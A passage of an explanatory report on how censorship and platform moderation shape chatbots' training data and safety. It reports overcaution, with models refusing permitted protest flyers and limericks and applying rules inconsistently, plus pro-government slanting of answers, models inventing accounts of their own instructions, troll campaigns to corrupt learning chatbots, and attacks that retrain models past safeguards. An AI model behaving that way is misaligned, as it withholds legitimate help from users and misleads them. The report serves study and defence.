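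DeepSeek-R1's training text included at least those facts, because a model can't leave out a fact it never learned. The model probably learned in post-training not to mention them.

Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and judged DeepSeek's answer the more favourable to China on 99% of their questions, in both Chinese and English. This makes it harder to measure state influence by the gap between languages. *Cross-Model Audit*, also on the project's website, notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro has only a small gap because it favours China in both languages. Judged by the gap alone, it could look less biased than an American model that is critical of China in English and milder in Chinese.

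Other evidence about Chinese models is harder to use. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) covers two reports from February 2026 that found models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba promoting pro-Beijing views as well as refusing questions. For one report, the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe its internal instructions. That description may be accurate, but models can also invent plausible accounts of themselves.

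NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. Ten Western tools corrected the claims they were given, but NewsGuard tested them on only two of the ten, so the results aren't directly comparable.

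Restrictions can also affect answers that have nothing to do with politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. CEIAS describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which about 19% of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote was insecure. Adding a sensitive detail, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. Nobody has shown why, but a company that uses the model only for programming could still be affected by how the model's developer handled politics.

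### Ten models and a protest flyer

American models also treat governments unequally. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It asked each model, in English, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board's researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of these laws apply.

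The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Individual models varied widely.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
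| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals mentioned local law. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king, although nobody in the test was in Thailand. Other refusals cited rules that the models didn't follow consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, citing a rule against criticising any political leader in a protest context, but it wrote all five against Donald Trump.

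The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for countries with both permissive and restrictive legal climates. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters.

That last finding suggests an explanation that doesn't involve censored text. A model trained not to put users at risk might refuse to help with a protest in Saudi Arabia for the same reason it refuses to help with a dangerous stunt. This would discourage criticism of the governments that punish it most, even if no government had influenced the training data.

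Some individual results also don't match how restrictive the local law is. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech, but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, although Turkey enforces its laws against such criticism. The models may be reacting to how controversial a subject is, or how often warnings appear next to it in their training text, rather than to the law itself.

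The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. It says biases in training data, the interaction of different post-training methods and deliberate restrictions could be responsible, alone or together. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study but got no immediate reply, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

### Separating the text, the post-training and the output filter

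A missing or slanted answer can result from the text a model learned from, its post-training or an output filter. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the other two fixed.

A researcher can test for an output filter by running the same weights with and without the developer's software. If an answer appears on the researcher's own computer but not in the developer's app, the app is blocking it. The researcher can test for the effect of post-training by comparing the finished chat model with its base model, which has only been through pretraining. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so the researcher gives it the start of a sentence to complete. Testing the effect of the training text takes more work, because the researcher has to train two copies of a model on different text and give both the same post-training.

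Suppose a researcher asks 100 factual questions about events that China censors. The base model gets 80 right, the chat model run on the researcher's computer gets 50, and the same chat model in the developer's app gets 30. Post-training then accounts for 30 of the lost answers and the app's filter for 20. The base model may have missed the other 20 because censors had removed the relevant text, or only because the questions were obscure. If a copy trained on uncensored text gets 90 right, missing text explains about 10 of those 20 misses.

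These counts can make the later stages look weaker than they are. The app's filter may also block the questions that the base model couldn't answer, but switching the filter off would not show this, because the answers would still be wrong.

None of the studies makes all three comparisons on one model.

| Study | What changed | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Roberts, encyclopedias | The text | Censorship from other differences between the two sites |
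| Waight and colleagues, training experiment | The text | State text that was added from critical text that was removed |
| Waight and colleagues, language audits | The language of the question | Training text from post-training that differs by language |
| Pan and Xu | The developer and the language | Data choices, post-training and output filters |
| R1dacted, as described by CEIAS | The software around the weights | Training text from post-training |
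| Oversight Board | The country in the request | Training text from post-training |

The language audits are the easiest results to overinterpret. A company may do most of its post-training in English, so that its model learns to give balanced answers about governments more reliably in English than in Chinese or Turkmen. That would widen the gap between languages even if the training text were equally fair in all of them. The training experiment changes only the text, so it supports Waight and colleagues' explanation, but it can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from text.

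The models in Pan and Xu's study come from different developers and may differ in every respect. Pan and Xu asked their questions through programming interfaces, which may have their own output filters. In manual tests, they found that Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the whole conversation. Only software outside the model can erase a conversation, so at least one Chinese service used output filters in addition to whatever it had done in training.

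The Oversight Board switched off the content filters that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services add, so those filters can't explain its results. Any filters the model developers built in would have stayed on. The differences between models also suggest that shared web text is not the main cause. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast probably learned from many of the same web pages, but one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none. Llama's weights are public, so a researcher could run the base-model comparison on it without Meta's help.

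The training experiment tested the effect of adding state text, but no study here tested the effect of removing text on its own. Such a test would train two copies of a model, one on an archive of posts that includes those censors later deleted, and the other on the same archive without them. The timed collections of Weibo posts show that such archives can exist. Testing removal matters more for a chatbot that learns on a moderated platform, because most platforms remove far more text than they write.

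## Whether safe behaviour survives a move to another platform

Developers usually test a chatbot on the kinds of messages they expect it to receive. If they base those expectations on a moderated platform, a good result applies only to messages like those the platform allows. Carry-over refers to whether behaviour that was safe on one platform stays safe after the chatbot moves to another or the platform changes its rules.

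### Three ways to lose a filter

The simplest case is a chatbot with fixed weights, which replies to any given message the same way after it moves to a new platform. "Safe" meant that it rarely replied badly to the mix of messages on the old platform. The new platform has a different mix, and may also have different standards for what counts as a bad reply. If the developer moves the chatbot back, it behaves as it did at first.

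If the chatbot keeps learning on the new platform, its safety also depends on what it learns there, so a test on moving day will soon be out of date. Moving back doesn't undo what it learned unless the developer restores a saved copy of the earlier weights, database or memory.

In the third case, the chatbot stays where it is and the platform loosens its rules, as Meta did in January 2025. The messages change much as they would after a move, and so does the training data if the chatbot is still learning. But the developer has done nothing that would normally prompt new tests, even though the chatbot's safe behaviour depended on a policy that somebody else could change at any time. The change in messages may also be gradual, because the users are the same people and some will take time to try out the new limits.

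### A bound on the error after a move

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much worse a fixed model can do when its data starts coming from somewhere else. Their theorem covers models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse a message. For an old and a new platform, its main terms are

error on the new platform ≤ error on the old platform + ½d + λ

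The error on the old platform is the share of decisions that the model gets wrong there, which the developer can measure.

The distance d measures how much the two platforms differ in ways that could affect a model's decisions. Two models of the same type may disagree with each other more often on one platform than on the other. If they disagree about 1% of the old platform's messages and 6% of the new one's, the gap is 5 percentage points. The distance d is twice the largest gap that any pair of such models produces.

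The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two platforms that any single model could achieve. It is small if one model could do well on both, and large if the platforms require opposite decisions about the same messages. Suppose 3% of the messages on each platform ask about a leader whom one platform expects chatbots to discuss and the other expects them to avoid. Every model gets those messages wrong on one platform or the other, so λ is at least 3 points. A model with an error of 1% on the old platform, a ½d of 5 points and a λ of 3 points could have an error of up to 9% on the new one.

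A developer can estimate the distance by training a classifier to predict which platform each message came from. The more accurate the classifier is, the further apart the platforms are. This doesn't require knowing the right decision for any message. Estimating λ is harder because somebody has to label messages from the new platform.

The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more messages and grows with the complexity of the model. For a network with billions of weights, this term would be far above 100% with any realistic sample. The bound can therefore help a chatbot developer think about a move to another platform, but it can't guarantee that safe behaviour will survive the move.

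The bound helps least when the old platform lacked a whole kind of message, so that the selection function for it was zero. Suppose slurs make up 2% of messages on the new platform and the old one blocked them all. Two models could agree about every message on the old platform and disagree about every slur, so ½d is at least 2 points. If no pair of models has a larger gap and λ is close to zero, the model's error can rise by at most 2 points. The bound would hold even if the model mishandled every slur. The developer could not tell from measurements on the old platform whether it would, because there were no slurs there to test it on.

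The theorem also assumes that the model stays fixed and that messages arrive at random from a stable mix. A chatbot that keeps learning breaks the first assumption, and users who look for weaknesses and repeat whatever works break the second.

### Detectors that failed on new platforms

In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a detector on COLD, a collection of comments from the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Weibo, and ran it unchanged on 500 new comments from each of four platforms. They also estimated each platform's distance from COLD, on a scale where 0 means a classifier can't distinguish the two and 2 means it always can.

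| Where the comments came from | Distance from COLD | Offensive comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| COLD, comments kept out of training | | 88.4% |
| Zhihu | 0.96 | 53.0% |
| Tieba | 1.32 | 49.0% |
| Weibo | 1.67 | 33.7% |
| Xiaohongshu | 1.69 | 14.3% |

The detector caught less on more distant platforms, but distance can't explain why it did so much worse on Xiaohongshu than on Weibo. The bound doesn't help explain the difference, because it allows an error of 100%. It adds half of 1.69, or about 85 percentage points, to the detector's error of about 16% on COLD.

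Most of the failure did not show in the overall accuracy. The detector labelled 65.2% of the Xiaohongshu comments correctly, while a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 66.4%.

New comments from Weibo, which had supplied part of the training data, differed from COLD almost as much as those from Xiaohongshu, which had supplied none. Ren and colleagues suspect that this was due to differences in when the data was collected, what topics it covered and how it was prepared. If so, a platform's comments can come to differ from a model's training data even when the model stays on that platform.

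Some of the decline may come from the test itself. Many of the offensive comments relied on sarcasm or innuendo, and the human annotators agreed with one another only 77.5% of the time. But further training on 320 comments that the detector had got wrong raised the share of offensive comments it caught on Xiaohongshu to 49.4%, so it could learn at least part of what it had missed. Training on 320 random comments instead made it worse on average across the platforms. A model that keeps learning from whatever arrives on a new platform may therefore not adapt well to it.

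*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports a similar sharp drop in performance for models that screen posts for signs of mental illness. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, the models scored at least 0.983 on data like their training data and between 0.596 and 0.703 on other platforms.

These classifiers are not chatbots, but chatbot developers use similar ones to clean training data and check replies. Moving to another platform can weaken the developer's own filters while also removing those of the original platform.

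### From ten times the abuse to ninety

In the earlier example, people write 20 abusive messages in every 1,000 and moderation removes 18 of them. If the chatbot moves to a platform with the same kind of users but no moderation, the proportion of abusive messages it receives rises about tenfold.

Now suppose 50 people agree to corrupt the chatbot and each send it four abusive messages. That adds 200 abusive messages to the original 1,000.

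| Who is writing | Abusive share with the filter | Abusive share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 2 in 982, or 0.2% | 20 in 1,000, or 2% |
| Ordinary users and the group | 22 in 1,002, or 2.2% | 220 in 1,200, or 18.3% |

Losing the filter and attracting the group together raise the abusive share about ninetyfold. Suspensions would widen the difference between the platforms. If the old platform suspended each member of the group after one message, the group would send only 50 messages there, and the abusive share on that platform would be about 0.7%.

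The numbers are invented, and real groups could be much larger or smaller. Tay was, loosely, XiaoIce's approach moved to Twitter, but it provides no real figures to replace the invented ones.

A fixed chatbot's bad replies grow in proportion to the number of abusive messages it receives. If it replies badly to 30% of them, it gives on average 0.6 bad replies to the 2 messages that get through the old filter, 6 to the 20 on the new platform, and 66 once the group arrives. A chatbot that learns from the messages may also start replying badly to more than 30% of them.

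The closest controlled experiment on that second effect concerns images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. They then gave each version 10,000 requests, nine tenths of them likely to provoke something unsafe. With no unsafe pictures in training, 16.6% of the results were unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. Unsafe results rose proportionally much less than the share of unsafe training pictures, and most of the increase came from the first few percentage points.

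The unsafe share mattered more than the number of unsafe pictures. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 26.2% unsafe results in a collection of one million but 20.6% in a collection of eight million. This suggests that a large supply of harmless messages on the new platform could dilute the abuse.

All of the increase came from the provocative requests. With ordinary requests, about 1% of the results were unsafe whatever the training data contained, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have missed the increase.

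The experiment only partly shows what would happen if a platform loosened its rules. Friedrich and colleagues trained each model from scratch, whereas a chatbot on such a platform would receive the new material after its other training. Nudity and sexual content also responded most strongly to the training data, while hate and humiliation, which are closer to what made Tay notorious, showed no clear trend.

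### Facts that a model never learned

The strongest argument for filtering is that a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text. For another, they removed the 8% to 10% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. For a third, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

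The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the missing subject when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of text on the subject and 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a forbidden subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training.

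Ten thousand steps is not much training, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker would find good text harder to obtain than computing power. Text on any one specialised subject is also scarce on most platforms. If one token in a thousand concerned the missing subject, a chatbot would need to train on 300 billion tokens of posts to get as much text on it as these models did.

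The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking hindered this, so it and filtering complement each other. But no tested defence withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the answer in the prompt.

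A gap in training therefore does little to stop a chatbot that searches live posts from repeating the missing material. Suppose a chatbot learned on a platform that blocked all reports of deaths in a flood. Its weights contain nothing about the deaths, and its searches on that platform find nothing either. After a move to an uncensored platform, it could repeat a claim about the deaths from the first post it retrieves, whether that post is accurate or a rumour.

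### Abuse that a model never saw

Abusive language provides the best case against filtering, because a model has to recognise abuse to respond to it well. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on differently filtered text. In one series, they used increasingly strict thresholds to remove web pages that an automatic scorer rated as toxic. Models trained on more strictly filtered text produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. All the models had received extra training in recognising toxic text before the test, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed.

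The model that was best at recognising toxic text had been trained without the least toxic 8% of its pages. In a related experiment, removing all books from a training set cut toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%, so the two do not always fall by the same amount. The strictest toxicity filter also made a model 2.7% worse, on average, at answering questions on other subjects. But that filter had removed 39% of the text, and Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of data might explain the loss.

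Developers now train models much more after this stage, which could change the conclusions about filtering. To account for this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried several ways of making models less toxic after initial training. They first trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, to which they added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

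| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% of text from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store ideas. A model trained on few examples of an idea tends to store it mixed up with others, so suppressing it disturbs those as well. More examples make the idea easier to separate. In support of this, a simple classifier detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of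 a model trained on 4chan than from that of a model that wasn't.

Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. But the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its predictive ability. The benefit of toxic text peaked when it made up about 10% of the training data, then declined. The benefit also depended on steering. Attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded about 80% of the time against both models without steering. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one.

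These results don't justify exposing a chatbot to abuse on a new platform, because Li and colleagues trained their models on the 4chan text before applying the treatment. A chatbot that keeps learning after it moves would encounter the abuse after its safety training. Unless the developer repeats that training, the chatbot may end up more like the untreated 4chan model, which was the most toxic in the table.

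### Why facts and conduct differ

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two sets of results. Specialised facts are precise and appear in only a small part of the training text, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work the facts out. Tendencies such as rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, don't depend on precise knowledge. For example, a model can put together an insult from ordinary words.

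They present this as a hypothesis, but they tested part of it on models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than models trained on unfiltered text. On present evidence, filtering can cause a lasting lack of specialised knowledge, but there is no good reason to expect it to make good conduct last.

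Text that developers add to pretraining data can still have a lasting effect on a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well lowered a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after post-training but did not disappear. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) mentions earlier work that used machine-written text to make pretraining examples safer while keeping as much of their information as possible. Those models became much more robust to later harmless training. Platform moderators rarely do anything comparable, since they delete insults without putting patient replies in their place.

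All these experiments used developer filters, like the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from a new model's pretraining data. Developer filters are an imperfect substitute for a platform's moderation because they can cover all of a model's training data from the start, while a platform filters only its own posts. A chatbot built on a general language model has probably been trained on text about Tiananmen, and on thousands of slurs, before it reaches a moderated platform. Moderation there can stop it from learning new facts but can't remove what it has already learned.

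Gaps in a model's knowledge are therefore most likely to last when they concern events after pretraining, or subjects that a state has removed from nearly all the text in a language. Even then, the model may learn the facts from posts with disguised spellings. The experiments didn't test this, because their filters removed documents without changing what anyone wrote.

### Harmless training that weakens safety training

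A chatbot that keeps learning can become less safe even if nobody abuses it. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. They scored its safety by combining how often it refused harmful requests, how truthful it was and how little social bias it showed. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100. A Mistral model's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

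*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations. One is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply and a small part of the weights, so later training can easily disturb it. Another is that models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour because pretraining used far more data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the problem is inherent in further training, not only a result of hostile data.

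How much safety a chatbot loses seems to vary a great deal. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing harmless datasets caused comparatively modest safety losses in its tests, and that moderation software flagged examples in some of them. Guo, Wu and Yiu put older models through three abrupt changes of subject, which may do more damage than a steady supply of ordinary conversation.

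Developers can prevent much of the loss. When Guo, Wu and Yiu added safety examples to each round, amounting to a tenth of the data, the Llama model kept a safety score of 64.8. Their own method raised this to 85.2. It estimates which changes to the weights would most affect safe behaviour and limits those changes during training. It also tests the model after each subject and briefly retrains it if its refusals have declined too much. The model did almost as well on the three subjects as with unrestricted training, scoring 61.4 instead of 62.7.

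Filtering the original training data doesn't prevent this kind of loss. Friedrich and colleagues further trained their image generators on pictures that four separate classifiers had all rated safe. The share of unsafe results from the model with the cleanest original data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model remained safer than the one with the most unsafe original data, but its advantage shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the models that lacked biological knowledge still lacked it after harmless training, which fits the distinction between facts and conduct.

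A platform's filter can also hide this loss until the chatbot moves. Suppose a chatbot replies badly to 5% of hostile messages at release, and to 40% after a year of training on polite conversations. If 20 of every 1,000 messages people write are hostile and the filter lets two of them through, bad replies rise from 0.1 to 0.8 per 1,000 messages written, which is easy to miss. On a platform that lets all 20 through, the same chatbot gives 8 bad replies per 1,000. The developer sees a tenfold jump after the move and may blame the new platform's users for all of it, although the chatbot as first released would have given only one bad reply per 1,000 there.

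## Finding a hidden filter and replacing it with a known one

A developer can avoid this kind of surprise by measuring the old platform's filter before the move and by building safeguards that don't depend on it. Outsiders can measure only parts of the filter, and every safeguard has drawbacks.

### Copying posts before they disappear

The most direct way to measure removal is to copy posts as they appear and check later which ones are gone. Unlike platforms' own reports, the copies preserve the removed text. If a developer copies 1,000 insults and finds 900 gone a week later, a chatbot that learns from week-old posts on that platform receives about a tenth of the insults people post. Developers need to check more than once, because platforms take anything from minutes to months to remove posts.

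Some of the missing posts will have been deleted by their writers. Error messages can help distinguish these from the platform's removals, as Weibo's partly did in 2012. The count misses posts that vanish before the first copy is made. Keeping deleted posts also creates a privacy problem, since people may have deleted them out of regret. A developer can limit this problem by keeping only the topic, length and time of each vanished post.

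Copying can't detect messages that the platform blocks before anyone sees them. To find those, the developer has to send test messages, as Citizen Lab did on WeChat. A chatbot's developer is well placed to do this because the chatbot can receive the messages. If testers send it 1,000 prepared messages from ordinary accounts and 940 arrive, the developer knows which 60 the platform blocked. But the test covers only phrases the testers thought to include, and the platform may suspend their accounts.

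### Comparing what two countries see

A developer can find posts that a platform withholds in one country by running the same searches at the same time from accounts in two countries. The platform must classify each account under the intended country, which WeChat does based on the phone number used at registration.

Ranking complicates the comparison, because platforms show different posts even to people in the same country. A second account in each country makes it possible to measure that variation. Suppose two German accounts differ in 8% of their results, while a German and a Turkish account differ in 11%. Only the extra 3 points could be due to the country, and some of that might reflect local tastes. Opening each missing post directly by its URL would show whether the platform had withheld it or only ranked it lower.

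This method can't find posts that the platform removed everywhere. Differences between countries' training data can also have causes other than moderation. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* reports that LinkedIn was already training AI on profiles and public posts from the United States and elsewhere before it began using those from the EU, the UK, Canada and Hong Kong.

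### Bluesky's public labels

Moderation on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, is unusually easy to study because the platform publishes one stream of all posts and another of the labels that its moderation service attaches to them, such as "porn", "threat" or "rude". Anyone can combine the two to see the text of a post with its labels. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels this way between March and December 2025.

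They also read 1,000 random posts and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under Bluesky's own policy. The moderation service had labelled only 0.6% of the posts. A developer who left out every labelled post would therefore reduce the unsafe share only to about 2.1%. These figures are approximate because they rest on 27 unsafe posts and six labelled ones.

Two further samples showed that the service misses some unsafe posts and labels some safe ones. The researchers judged 34.6% of 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones to be unsafe, and 16.3% of 1,000 labelled posts to be safe. Software assigns the labels for sexual content, graphic images and self-harm, while human moderators assign those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The labels that matter most for a chatbot's manners therefore depend on how many posts the moderators have time to read.

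A developer can't assume that another platform filters the way Bluesky does. Bluesky's moderation policy is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is more than 26,000, and the two networks attract different users.

### Repeating the tests

Platforms change their rules, sometimes without announcing it, so a developer has to repeat these measurements. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly measures chatbot refusals. Every two weeks it asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and recorded which pages they refused.

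Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion. OpenAI had not announced either change.

However, a developer who sends each test message only once could mistake random variation for a new rule, or miss a real one. GPT-4.1 had not refused a page on anti-abortion movements in the regular runs, but it refused 75 times when Dai and colleagues repeated the request 100 times.

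The system measures what chatbots refuse to write, but a developer could test how a platform treats users' posts in much the same way. Testers would send the same messages from the same kinds of account every two weeks and repeat any test whose result had changed. A fixed list of messages soon becomes dated, since one written in January can't include the name of a flood that happens in June. The developer can add new messages but should keep the old ones for comparison.

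### Messages that nobody wrote

None of these methods can detect a message that someone decided not to write, because they all start from existing text. Test messages can give false reassurance because a tester has little to lose by sending a political insult. All 1,000 test messages might arrive on a platform where ordinary users are too frightened to send such messages.

This gap matters less for safety than for understanding the old platform. The developer mainly needs to know how the chatbot handles what people on the new platform will write, and can collect examples there or pay testers to write them. Reweighting the old logs can't replace these examples, because it can't add kinds of messages that the logs don't contain.

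### A filter of the developer's own

The most obvious replacement for the platform's filter is a developer filter on incoming data, which moves with the chatbot.

General-purpose AI models can do this job moderately well. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.5 detailed instructions based on Bluesky's policy, it caught 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. With that filter, about a third of the unsafe posts would still reach the chatbot, and nearly half of the posts it removed would be harmless.

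Screening everything also takes a lot of computing power. Gemma 4, an open model that did almost as well, processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute. Bluesky's users wrote about 2,600 posts a minute on average, so checking them all at that speed would take more than 50 copies of the model running constantly.

Even a filter the developer chose and understands can be bad. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026) audited four filters that developers have used to clean pretraining data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They ran all seven on English web sentences, focusing on those that mentioned gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of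 those the guardrails had flagged.

These figures are not error rates for web text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are probably harder to judge. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences. A developer with trillions of words of pretraining text may accept losing many harmless sentences to remove one harmful one, but that loss is more serious for a chatbot that learns from a few thousand messages a day.

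The mistakes also affected some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. One classifier flagged a medical description of how to examine a wart. The filters also let through 2,948 sentences that one guardrail classed as toxic or demeaning, although the students' verdicts suggest that many of those were harmless too.

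Stranisci and colleagues could examine these mistakes because they still had the flagged sentences. A developer can do the same by regularly reading a random sample of what the filter removed and another of what it let through. Unlike the 500 sentences, random samples would let the developer estimate the filter's overall error rate.

### Approval, delay and testing

Pandorabots, the company behind the chatbot Mitsuku, relied on people to decide what the bot could learn. Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?* quotes Pandorabots' chief executive, Lauren Kunze, who told Quartz that the company's bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything they retained "globally". She said trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt Mitsuku and had failed. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include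 the number of harmful lessons the supervisors rejected.

Human approval takes a lot of work. If a chatbot received a million messages a day and reviewers spent ten seconds on each, checking them all would take about 350 people working eight hours a day. Checking 1% would take four people, but the chatbot could then learn only from that 1%. Reviewers also get tired, and may approve a series of harmless-looking lessons that together make the chatbot less careful. Approval works best for facts and short written rules, which a person can read and understand. With weight updates, a reviewer can approve the training examples but can't see what the model will learn from them.

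A delay before learning gives the platform time to remove posts and the developer time to notice an attack, but a week's delay also keeps the chatbot a week behind on news and slang. A loosely moderated platform will remove few posts, so a delay there helps only if the developer uses the time to check the data. On a strictly moderated platform, the delay makes the chatbot more dependent on the hidden filter. The developer can track that dependence by copying posts immediately and recording which have disappeared by the time training starts.

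Tests before each update can catch a bad version before it reaches users, and Cursor already tests every new version of its coding agent. Testing takes time and computing power, and it finds only the problems that somebody thought to test for. It can also miss a slow decline if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose an update passes if it lowers a chatbot's safety score by no more than 0.1 points, and a new version ships every five hours. The score could drop by more than 14 points in a month even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the original release would reveal the decline.

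When a chatbot moves to a new platform, the developer can switch off learning at first and only record the messages that arrive. This means turning off weight updates, live search, shared memories and anything else that lets new text change the chatbot's behaviour. Users may find the chatbot out of date in the meantime. The trial also shows only how the existing chatbot responds to the new messages. To find out what it would learn from them, the developer can train a separate copy on the recorded messages and test it without releasing it. This can still fail if trolls ignore the chatbot during the trial and attack it later.

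### What disclosure law would tell a buyer

A company that wants to buy a chatbot or build a product on one may ask whether the chatbot's training data passed through a strict filter. Two EU disclosure rules could give some background, but neither would answer the question.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers must state whether they trained on users' conversations with the model or on data from their other services, and whether the model keeps training on new data. They must list the web domains that supplied the most text and describe how they removed illegal content. The template has no field for what a source platform had blocked, removed or promoted before the developer collected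 the text.

The rules also require little disclosure about learning after release. Developers don't have to disclose text that a model retrieves while answering unless the model learns from it. If they keep training a model, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would change it significantly. A developer who ships a version every five hours could release nearly 900 versions between two scheduled updates.

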